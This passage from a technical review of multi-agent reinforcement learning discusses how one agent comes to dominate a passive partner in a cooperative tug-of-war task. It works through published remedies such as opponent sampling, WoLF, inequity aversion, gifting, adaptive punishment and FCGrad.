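| Opponents in training | Humanoid: won | Humanoid: lost | Ant: won | Ant: lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest version only | 25 | 53 | 34 | 41 |
| Last fifth of the history | 40 | 40 | 36 | 42 |
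| Last half of the history | 63 | 17 | 36 | 41 |
| Whole history | 35 | 54 | 50 | 32 |

Agents trained against only the latest version of their opponent won least often, with both the ant and the humanoid body. The best range of versions to train against depended on the body. Bansal and colleagues suggest that an untrained ant is still a useful opponent in a small ring, whereas an untrained humanoid falls over within a few steps, so its opponent learns nothing.

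These percentages do not measure how well a losing agent recovers. In the Sumo experiment, each policy trained against earlier versions of itself, so there was no second learner to fall behind. The evidence that sampling prevents lock-in comes from comparing training curves for ants in Run to Goal, where the agent that fell behind was weaker but not passive.

In COMPROMISE, a partner from earlier in training might even give a passive agent less to learn from. Such a partner hardly drags the agent, so the agent would be free to move but would pass over its landmark by chance less often. TeamReg adds another difficulty because it rewards an agent for doing what its partner predicts. On SPREAD, where agents must cover a set of landmarks, Roy and colleagues found that agents' actions and their predictions of each other's actions were both small at first. If the same holds in COMPROMISE, TeamReg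 with an early version of the partner would reward the agent for hardly moving.

### A temporary reward for basic skills

Older opponents are no help to an agent that cannot yet beat anyone. A humanoid that cannot walk will almost never win Run to Goal by acting at random, so Bansal and colleagues began training with an exploration reward, which the agent receives at every step for basic skills. For ants in Run to Goal, this reward increased with forward speed and with staying upright, and decreased with effort, impacts and distance from the goal. They then phased it out:

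$$r_t = \alpha\, s_t + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{1}[t = T]\,R$$

Here $s_t$ is the exploration reward at step $t$, and $R$ is the reward for the result, which the agent receives only at the last step, $T$. The weight $\alpha$ falls steadily from 1 to 0. Halfway through this phase, each step earns half the exploration reward and a win is worth 500 instead of 1000. The phase typically took up 10–15% of training, after which only the result counted.

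Bansal and colleagues report that their agents could not find the reward for winning without an exploration reward, but they give no figures for this. In Sumo and in a penalty shoot-out, they found that agents whose exploration reward was phased out clearly beat agents that kept it throughout training alongside the reward for the result. The Sumo agents that kept it learned only to stand and move towards the centre of the ring, and the shoot-out defender learned to stand up but not to defend. The comparison therefore supports phasing out the exploration reward, but it doesn't test whether agents need one at the start.

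Among the remedies in this section, a temporary reward is the most promising for an agent that has never learned its goal. In COMPROMISE, both agents could at first receive a small reward for getting closer to their own landmarks. A passive agent would then get feedback at every step and have a reason to pull before it had ever scored. Since the reward would encourage both agents to pull, they might begin with a tug-of-war. The passive agent would also have to score often enough during this phase for its ordinary reward to keep it pulling afterwards. Otherwise, it might become passive again if a predictability term were still in force.

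Bansal and colleagues did not try this with a passive partner. Their untrained bodies resemble an agent that never learned its goal, but we can learn little from them about an agent that has learned to yield.

### Learning faster when losing

Bowling and Veloso (2002), in *Multiagent learning using a variable learning rate*, proposed the "win or learn fast" (WoLF) principle for adjusting how fast an agent learns. The agent takes large learning steps while it is losing, to adapt quickly, and small ones while it is winning, because the other agent will probably change its policy soon and anything learned against the current policy may not stay useful.

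To judge whether it is losing, an agent compares its current policy with an alternative. In the theoretical version, the alternative is its policy $\pi_1^e$ from a Nash equilibrium, and agent 1 is winning if

$$V_1(\pi_1, \pi_2) > V_1(\pi_1^e, \pi_2)$$

where $V_1$ is its expected payoff. Both sides use the partner's current policy, $\pi_2$. An agent usually doesn't know an equilibrium, so the practical version uses the average of its own past policies and estimates the payoffs by Q-learning. In most experiments the learning rate for losing was two or four times the rate for winning.

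The partner's return does not appear in this test, so an agent can count as winning while it earns very little. Suppose that agent 1's payoffs are as follows:

| | Agent 2 plays X | Agent 2 plays Y |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 plays A | 0 | 3 |
| Agent 1 plays B | 1 | 2 |

Suppose also that agent 2's payoffs give the game a single equilibrium, in which both agents play each action half the time. Agent 1 then earns 1.50. If agent 2 instead plays X 90% of the time and agent 1 plays B 90% of the time, agent 1 earns only 1.02. It would earn even less, 0.70, by switching to its equilibrium policy, so by the WoLF test it is winning and should learn slowly. Its payoff is low because of agent 2's play, and its own policy is a fairly good response.

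The proof covers repeated games with two players and two actions each. If both players use WoLF and take very small steps, their policies converge to a Nash equilibrium. Conitzer and Sandholm (2006) point out in *AWESOME* that the proof also assumes each player can observe the probabilities with which the other chooses its actions.

The change of speed matters in games such as Matching Pennies, where ordinary gradient learners circle the equilibrium without reaching it. WoLF learners that learn twice as fast when losing as when winning, and that start close enough to the equilibrium, cut their distance from it to a quarter with each full circle. In Chicken, gradient learners normally settle into one of the two equilibria where one agent yields to the other, whether or not they use WoLF, so convergence to an equilibrium does not rule out domination.

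WoLF also did well in some games that the proof doesn't cover. In Littman's football game, policies trained with it fared better against specially trained challengers than policies trained at either fixed learning rate. In a navigation task where two agents headed for the same goal square and one had to step aside on the first move, learners reached an equilibrium just as well without it. All the agents in these experiments were active learners, so the results don't show whether WoLF can help a passive partner.

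A faster learning rate does not help an agent that has seen no reward, because the rate multiplies a gradient of zero. The practical version of WoLF uses no gradient and instead moves the policy towards the action with the highest estimated value. If all the estimates are equal, the agent counts as losing and moves quickly towards whichever tied action it picks, so it may settle on an arbitrary action sooner than a slow learner would.

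An agent that has learned to yield may be stuck in a poor local optimum, a policy that is better than any similar policy but worse than some very different one. Sunehag and colleagues distinguish this problem from learning that stalls because gradients are close to zero. If a predictability term has made passivity such an optimum, small departures from it lower the agent's total objective. A larger learning rate then mostly returns the agent to passivity faster, although a very large step might happen to move it out of the optimum.

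### Adapting without opening a new weakness

A losing agent that catches up may have learned to beat only the opponent it trained with. Bansal and colleagues saw this overfitting in long training runs. They tried training three policies together, with each playing against current and past versions of all three. In Sumo, the best humanoid trained this way performed significantly better than the best of three trained separately. For ants, the two methods gave similar results, possibly because the separately trained ants behaved similarly to one another.

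In *Safe adaptation in multiagent competition*, Shen and How (2022) studied what happens when an agent adapts to an opponent that is exploiting it. Their two agents control different joints of one simulated body, either a swimmer or an ant. One agent earns reward for moving the body forward and the other for moving it backward. The agents are physically linked, as they are in COMPROMISE, but this game is zero-sum.

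The forward agent first trained a group of five policies against a group of five opponents. Shen and How then trained an exploiter to beat the forward agent's policies and froze it. After ten episodes against this exploiter, the forward agent had to adapt. It did so by training against a model of the opponent, which it updated as it learned. The model minimises an objective with three parts:

$$\hat{\pi} = \arg\min_{\pi}\Big[D(\Pi, \pi) + \lambda_1 L_{\text{copy}}(\pi) + \lambda_2 L_{\text{win}}(\pi)\Big]$$

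The first part, $D$, keeps the model close to the original group of opponents, $\Pi$. The second makes it copy the exploiter's actions from the ten recorded episodes. The third trains it to beat the forward agent's current policies, so it finds weaknesses before a real opponent does. The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set how much the second and third parts count.

A second exploiter started as a copy of the frozen one and kept learning to exploit the forward agent as it adapted. The forward agent's performance against the frozen exploiter measures adaptation, and its performance against the learning one measures safety. Shen and How scaled both measures so that training directly against the frozen exploiter scores 1 for adaptation and 0 for safety, while training against only the original group scores 0 for adaptation and 1 for safety.

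| Training opponent | Swimmer: adaptation | Swimmer: safety | Ant: adaptation | Ant: safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen exploiter | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Original group | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Full model | 0.50 | 1.01 | 0.60 | 0.79 |
| Model not kept close to the group | 0.67 | −0.92 | 0.76 | −0.60 |
| Model that does not copy the exploiter | −0.16 | 0.69 | 0.06 | 0.89 |
| Model not trained to win | 0.52 | 1.07 | 0.48 | 0.25 |

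An agent that adapted to the first exploiter without staying prepared for the original group became easy for the second to exploit. The full model adapted somewhat less but kept most of the safety. Training the model to win made little difference for the swimmer but improved safety considerably for the ant. These scores may be somewhat inflated, because Shen and How chose the two weights using results against the same two exploiters.

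The forward agent was losing but not passive, and it had already learned its task against five opponents. The method therefore shows how an active agent can respond safely to exploitation. A passive agent would first have to learn to pursue its own goal.

Separate rewards also weaken the method's safety argument. Shen and How use the original group as a stand-in for an equilibrium because an equilibrium policy in a two-player zero-sum game limits how much any opponent can take. Equilibrium policies offer no such guarantee in mixed-motive games. In Chicken, for example, always swerving is part of an equilibrium, so an agent that stayed close to it would keep yielding.

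Training with varied partners does not necessarily prevent an agent from yielding. The six agents that Rachum and colleagues trained on Chicken met random opponents in every episode and still formed lasting hierarchies, because they could recognise which opponents to yield to. Continued learning does not always protect the losing agent either. In the language-model experiments by Garcia Segura and colleagues (2025), the shaper's partner in the Prisoner's Dilemma updated its policy after every episode and still ended up with almost nothing.

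## Changing the rewards so that domination stops paying

The training methods above don't change the rewards, so an agent still earns more by dragging a passive partner than by taking turns (50 points versus 35 in the worked example). An experimenter who controls the rewards can remove this advantage, but some ways of doing so encourage the weaker agent to stay passive or to obstruct its partner.

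### Sharing the whole reward

If both agents receive the sum of the two rewards, agent 1 no longer gains by exploiting its partner, but the partner now receives reward for agent 1's work. *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (Sunehag, Lever and colleagues, 2017) describes a "lazy agent" problem that arises when one agent learns something useful before the other. The second agent's exploration then interferes with the first agent and lowers the team's reward, which discourages the second agent from learning. In the paper's example, a two-player football team receives a reward for each goal. The weaker player's shots go in less often, so it learns not to shoot.

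Full sharing could make passivity more attractive in COMPROMISE than it is with separate rewards. A dragged agent normally risks little by pulling at random, because it earns almost nothing anyway. If it receives 10 points whenever agent 1 scores, random pulling reduces its reward by delaying agent 1. Agent 1 would also gain by towing the pair to both landmarks, so the return gap could still close even though only one agent had learned the task.

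Sunehag and colleagues saw lazy agents when a single learner controlled both players. Separate learners had a different difficulty. They often could not see what their teammate had done, so they received rewards that had nothing to do with their own actions. The proposed solution, value decomposition, gives each agent its own value function and assumes that the two add up to the value for the team:

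$$Q(h_1, h_2, a_1, a_2) \approx \tilde{Q}_1(h_1, a_1) + \tilde{Q}_2(h_2, a_2)$$

Here $h_i$ is agent $i$'s history of observations and actions. Training fits the sum to the team reward, and each agent then chooses actions using its own term. This worked much better than either alternative on a range of two-player maze tasks. Sharing network weights between the agents also helps against laziness, because both then learn the same policy.

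A team reward is the same whichever agent collects it, so the agents' individual returns can remain very unequal. In *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment*, Kim and Sycara (2025) trained four agents on their average reward in Cleanup. One agent learned to monopolise the apples, while another mostly cleared away the waste that stops apples growing.

A shared reward doesn't guarantee that agents learn to give way. In *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Malenfant and Richards (2025) gave two agents a door each but only one key between them. Each agent earned a small reward for opening its own door, and both earned a larger one if both doors were opened. To get the larger reward, the first agent to use the key had to drop it for the other. Every algorithm they tried, including value decomposition, reached the shared goal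 less often than random play. With value decomposition, the agents stopped dropping the key altogether.

Simple policy-gradient learners did much better than random once they could observe their own last action, although their success varied widely between runs. The agents could not see each other drop the key, which made the benefit of dropping it hard to trace. In COMPROMISE, the benefit of giving way is easier to observe, so a shared reward may work better there.

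### Counting part of the other agent's reward

Agents don't have to share everything for turn-taking to pay. In the worked example, a weight above 0.43 on the partner's return is enough. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, used a related approach based on social value orientation, a concept from psychology that describes how people weigh their own outcomes against those of others. Instead of a fixed weight on the partner's reward, each agent has a target for the ratio between the two rewards, expressed as an angle. Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness over Equality*, give the formula, which for two agents is

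$$\hat{r}_1 = r_1 - k\,\big|\theta^* - \theta\big|, \qquad \theta = \arctan\!\left(\frac{e_2}{e_1}\right)$$

Here $e_1$ and $e_2$ are running totals of each agent's recent reward, $\theta^*$ is the target angle, and $k$ sets the size of the penalty. A target of 45° favours equal rewards.

The effect is easiest to see if the penalty applies once, to the returns of a whole episode. Dragging gives an angle of 0° and taking turns gives 45°, a difference of about 0.785 radians, so dragging stops being the better choice when $0.785k$ exceeds 15, or $k$ exceeds about 19. Because the angle depends only on the ratio of the rewards, $k$ would have to be ten times larger if each landmark were worth 100 points. A weight on the partner's return needs no such adjustment. Taking turns and a tug-of-war at 20 points each also meet the target equally well, although the agent's own reward is still higher when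 they take turns.

McKee and colleagues compared populations whose agents had different targets with populations whose agents all had the same one. In two mixed-motive games, agents from the mixed populations developed more general policies that performed better. This result does not show how equally two agents would share reward. Mixing preferences within a pair could lead to domination, because an agent that values its partner's return highly enough will give way to a selfish partner.

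### Penalising the gap between the agents

Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, penalised inequality directly. They adapted a model from behavioural economics in which people dislike having less than others and, usually to a lesser extent, having more. With two agents, agent 1 maximises

$$U_1 = R_1 - \alpha \max(R_2 - R_1,\, 0) - \beta \max(R_1 - R_2,\, 0)$$

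The weight $\alpha$ sets the penalty for being behind, and $\beta$ the penalty for being ahead. If agent 1 drags its partner and the returns are 50 and 0, its utility is $50 - 50\beta$. If they take turns and earn 35 each, neither is penalized and agent 1's utility is 35. Agent 1 therefore does better by taking turns when $\beta$ exceeds 0.3. While agent 1 is ahead, its utility is the same as if it kept a share $1-\beta$ of its own return and received a share $\beta$ of its partner's. At the threshold it keeps 70%, which matches the share in the reward exchange of Willis and colleagues.

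The penalty for being behind lowers the dragged agent's utility from 0 to $-50\alpha$. It could help an agent that has never scored by giving it a signal whenever its partner scores. But the agent may learn to obstruct its partner before it learns to reach its own landmark. With $\alpha = 5$, holding the pair still would raise the dragged agent's utility from −250 to 0 without either agent scoring.

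Taking turns becomes an equilibrium when $\beta$ is above 0.3, but a tug-of-war remains one. If agent 2 always pulls its own way, agent 1 gets 20 by pulling back and $-50\alpha$ by giving way. The penalties thus turn the example from a Prisoner's Dilemma into a Stag Hunt.

Hughes and colleagues got their best results with $\alpha = 5$ and $\beta = 0.05$. This $\beta$ looks far too small to stop dragging, but it isn't directly comparable with 0.3. Agents in their games earn rewards at different times, so the researchers applied the penalties at every step to running totals that fade:

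$$e_{i,t} = \gamma\lambda\, e_{i,t-1} + r_{i,t}$$

A single reward therefore keeps adding to the penalty for many steps. Demir and colleagues used $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\lambda = 0.9$, so 89.1% of the running total remains after each step. With these values and $\beta = 0.05$, the penalty removes about 4.6 of the 10 points a dragging agent earns for each landmark. Agents that take turns also incur a penalty, because an agent that has just scored is briefly ahead. If the agents score alternately every 14 steps, this penalty is about 3.1 points per landmark.

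If we ignore the start and end of the episode and any penalty for being behind, dragging would be worth about 27 and taking turns about 24. The threshold for $\beta$ would be about 0.06 instead of 0.3, so a $\beta$ of 0.05 would be slightly too small. An $\alpha$ of 5 would be extreme in the same setting, because even with perfect alternation, an agent would lose about 307 points each time its partner scored and gain only 10 when it scored itself.

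The two penalties worked in different games. Hughes and colleagues tested groups of five agents that could fine each other. In Cleanup, the penalty for being ahead increased cooperation, while the penalty for being behind did not. In Harvest, whose rules are much like those of Commons Harvest, the penalty for being behind helped much more, even when only one of the five agents had it. That agent punished the others for taking too much. Agents in COMPROMISE cannot fine each other, but a dragged agent can still pull.

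Inequity aversion does not work reliably across training setups. When Kim and Sycara tried it in their version of Cleanup, with a different learning algorithm and fixed starting positions, the agents failed to learn effectively.

### Letting agents pay each other

Agent 1 earns 15 fewer points from taking turns than from dragging, while agent 2 earns 35 more. If agent 2 could give agent 1 between 15 and 35 points for taking turns, both would be better off than under dragging. Agent 1 would end up with more than 50 points and agent 2 with fewer than 20. Such transfers can therefore raise the total return without making the agents' returns equal.

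Lupu and Precup (2020), in *Gifting in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, gave ten agents in Harvest an action that split a gift of 1 point among the agents in front of them. They compared three rules for who pays:

- In zero-sum gifting, the giver loses the point.
- With a fixed budget, each agent can give away 40 points per episode at no cost to itself.
- With a replenishable budget, an agent earns 1 point to give away for every two apples it collects, again at no cost to itself.

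Without gifting, the agents overharvested from roughly episode 1,500 to 3,500 before their returns recovered. Both budget rules led to the same collapse in returns. Only the agents with zero-sum gifting avoided it, and they reached their best performance nearly 2,000 episodes earlier.

Generosity explains only part of this result. The training algorithm made the agents act at random some of the time, so they gave some points away by accident. Lupu and Precup think the agents learned to avoid this loss by removing others from the game with a beam, a skill that later helped them prevent overharvesting. Gifting almost disappeared under all three rules, because each agent did better by accepting gifts and giving none. Once training had settled, equality was about the same with and without gifting.

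*Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (2020) replaces the gifting action with a learned incentive function. The function takes the giver's observation and the other agents' actions, and outputs a reward for each of those agents. The giver calculates how these rewards will change the others' next policies, and adjusts the function to increase its own reward from the task. The basic method requires the recipients' parameters and gradients, but the giver can instead estimate them with a model. Like opponent shaping, the method rewards a partner only for behaviour that benefits the giver.

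This could lead the agents to take turns, but it could also lead one agent to reward the other for being passive. Suppose each agent pulls its own way and earns 20 points. Agent 1 could offer agent 2 between 20 and 30 points to let itself be dragged, and both would gain. Together they would then earn 50 points, compared with 70 if they took turns.

### Fining a partner that exploits

A fine can make dragging less attractive than taking turns. In the worked example, dragging earns an extra 15 points over five landmarks, so a fine of more than 3 points per landmark would be enough. Punishing usually lowers the punisher's own reward too, and is wasted on a partner that doesn't respond. *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games* (Tang, Kong and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that punishes less often when punishment isn't working.

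Each agent first trains a network to predict which of the other agent's actions would do most harm to its own reward. If the other agent has $|A|$ possible actions, an action counts as defection when the network gives it a probability above $1/|A|$. The punisher then pays up to $c$ and its target loses up to $\delta$, with larger amounts for more harmful actions. The method divides time into windows and punishes defection with probability

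$$p = 1 - \frac{\text{number of past windows in which punishment failed}}{\text{number of past windows}}$$

Punishment fails in a window if defection remains common and has not fallen noticeably.

Tang and colleagues tested this in four games with two to twelve agents, using five random seeds and equal values for $c$ and $\delta$. The method had the highest total reward in all four. In the Coin Game, the total was 24.6, compared with almost zero when the researchers replaced the trained network with an untrained one. Constant punishment also reached 24.6, because partners that were also learning soon stopped defecting. The adaptive probability mattered against partners with fixed rules, where it kept the punisher from losing reward on useless fines. But it also meant that a partner that kept defecting eventually faced less punishment.

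These totals don't show how the agents divided the reward. A passive partner might never punish, because its prediction network learns from changes in the partner's own reward. If the partner has never scored, its reward has never changed, and the only remaining training signal pushes the network towards giving every action the same probability, so no action exceeds the threshold for defection. The method also assumes a fixed list of actions, while agents in COMPROMISE choose forces of any size and direction.

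### Adjusting the update instead of the reward

Kim and Sycara left the task's rewards unchanged and altered how each agent learns from them. Their method, FCGrad, calculates two gradients for each agent. One, $g_{\text{ind}}$, would raise its own return, and the other, $g_{\text{col}}$, would raise the average return of all agents. If the two don't conflict, the agent follows a weighted sum of them. If they do, it follows the gradient of whichever return is lower, after removing the part that would reduce the other. An agent that earns less than average therefore updates in the direction

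$$g = g_{\text{ind}} - \frac{\langle g_{\text{ind}},\, g_{\text{col}}\rangle}{\|g_{\text{col}}\|^2}\, g_{\text{col}}$$

An agent that earns more than average uses the same formula with the two gradients exchanged.

Kim and Sycara compared the methods on three games, averaging over four random seeds. Unfair Coins has the same payoffs as the Coin Game, where an agent loses 2 points if the other takes its coin, but 15 in 16 coins are green and the rest are red. The table gives the Gini coefficient, which is lower when returns are more equal.

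| Training method | Unfair Coins | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own reward | 0.509 | 0.522 | 0.136 |
| Average reward | 0.474 | 0.558 | 0.182 |
| Inequity aversion | 0.122 | 0.536 | 0.087 |
| Weighted sum of gradients | 0.048 | 0.266 | 0.146 |
| FCGrad | 0.010 | 0.223 | 0.093 |

FCGrad had the most equal returns in two games. In the third, Harvest, inequity aversion produced slightly more equal returns, but its agents earned little. In Cleanup, FCGrad's agents earned about as much on average as agents trained on the average reward. A weighted sum of the two gradients, without any conflict rule, accounts for much of the improvement in the first two games, so the rule may matter less than using both gradients.

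In theory, under certain assumptions, FCGrad never lowers an agent's own return or the average return, and eventually makes the two equal. Starting from domination in the worked example, it could not equalize the returns without lowering agent 1's, because agent 1 gets 50 and the highest equal return is 35 each. When the gradients of an agent's own return and the average return point in exactly opposite directions, the formula gives zero and the agent stops changing. Agent 1's return could still fall if agent 2 learned to pull, because the guarantee covers only the effect of an agent's own updates.

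But if agent 2 has never scored, its own gradient is close to zero, so FCGrad detects no conflict. Agent 2 then follows the gradient of the average return, which discourages it from getting in agent 1's way and recreates the lazy agent problem.

### When abilities differ

All the calculations so far assume that both agents can earn the same amount. Suppose agent 2's landmark is worth only 5 points. A pair that takes turns then earns 35 and 17.5, and a penalty for inequality applies even though neither agent exploits the other. With $\alpha = 5$, agent 2 would lose 87.5 points and could reduce this loss by obstructing its partner.

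Demir and colleagues found this kind of behaviour in a version of Harvest where five agents earned 0.5 per apple and five earned 1.5. With inequity aversion, the low-reward agents fell behind and stopped moving. With a target angle of 45°, they kept moving but used their beams selectively to remove high-reward agents from the game, which narrowed the gap.

To correct this, Demir and colleagues compare each agent's recent reward with its own best and worst:

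$$\hat{e}_i = \frac{e_i - e_i^{\min}}{e_i^{\max} - e_i^{\min}}$$

In the example above, agent 1 can earn between 0 and 50 over a whole episode, and agent 2 between 0 and 25. When returns are scaled to these ranges, taking turns gives both agents a score of 0.7, while dragging gives scores of 1 and 0. The penalty then responds to exploitation and is unaffected by the difference in what a landmark is worth.

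A second change lets the experimenter give some agents larger penalties than others, and a third lets agents estimate each other's rewards from those they can see. In four games with unequal agents, combining the three changes led to more cooperation than the original methods did, and in Harvest the low-reward agents no longer targeted the others. The researchers tested the changes together and chose the penalties for each type of agent by hand, so it isn't clear how much each change contributed.

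Their correction could fail to detect a passive agent, because it takes the best and worst values from what the agent has experienced so far. An agent that has never scored has a range of zero, so its score is undefined. If a partner drags the agent across its landmark once, that single reward becomes the agent's best result and briefly counts as complete success.

Researchers also disagree about which outcome is fair. In Unfair Coins, when each agent takes only its own colour, the green agent earns 15 and the red agent earns 1 from every 16 coins. To equalise their returns, the red agent has to take about 3.5 green coins, which leaves both with 4.5 and cuts the total from 16 to 9. Kim and Sycara count this as a success because the worse-off agent gains. By Demir and colleagues' standard, the agents were already cooperating when each took its own colour.

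In *Designing Non-greedy Reinforcement Learning Agents with Diminishing Reward Shaping*, Sun, Chang and colleagues (2018) deliberately let stronger agents stay ahead. Their method reduces the value of a new reward if the agent has collected a lot recently. In the simplest version, rewards count in full up to a limit and then count for nothing. Each agent needs to know only its own rewards.

They tested it in a game where one agent moved twice as fast as the other. The slower agent collected more apples than before, but when apples were scarce the faster one still took most of them. In COMPROMISE, the experimenter could stop rewarding an agent for a second landmark within 28 steps of the first. Dragging would then earn no more than about 35. Agent 1 would lose nothing by also visiting its partner's landmark, but it would have no incentive to.

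### Agents with different owners

In a laboratory, one experimenter can change both agents' rewards, but elsewhere the agents may belong to different owners, and an owner whose agent dominates has no reason to accept a lower return. Full or partial sharing, a penalty for being ahead, a target angle and diminishing rewards all need a common designer or a binding rule, because an owner who adopts them alone gives up reward. Most also require agents to know each other's rewards, which an owner could misreport. FCGrad assumes that agents share their rewards and that all of them use the method.

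A selfish owner might still adopt some of the other methods. Learned incentives are trained to raise the giver's own return, and an agent that punishes exploitation can gain if its partner responds. A small penalty for being behind could benefit an agent's owner by making the agent harder to exploit.

Zero-sum gifting is less promising, since Lupu and Precup's agents stopped giving. Lupu and Precup point out that mutual generosity requires many opportunities to give and a way to identify agents that take without giving back. Their agents could not tell one another apart, but with only two agents, as in COMPROMISE, it is always clear which one failed to reciprocate.

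Owners might also agree to change the rewards before they know which agent will dominate. If each agent is equally likely to dominate, an owner can expect 25 points on average from domination and 35 from taking turns. An owner would refuse only if it thought its agent had more than a 70% chance of dominating. Even then, the other owner could offer compensation, because taking turns produces a higher total. The owners would need a way to enforce the agreement, since whichever agent was stronger after training would gain by breaking it.
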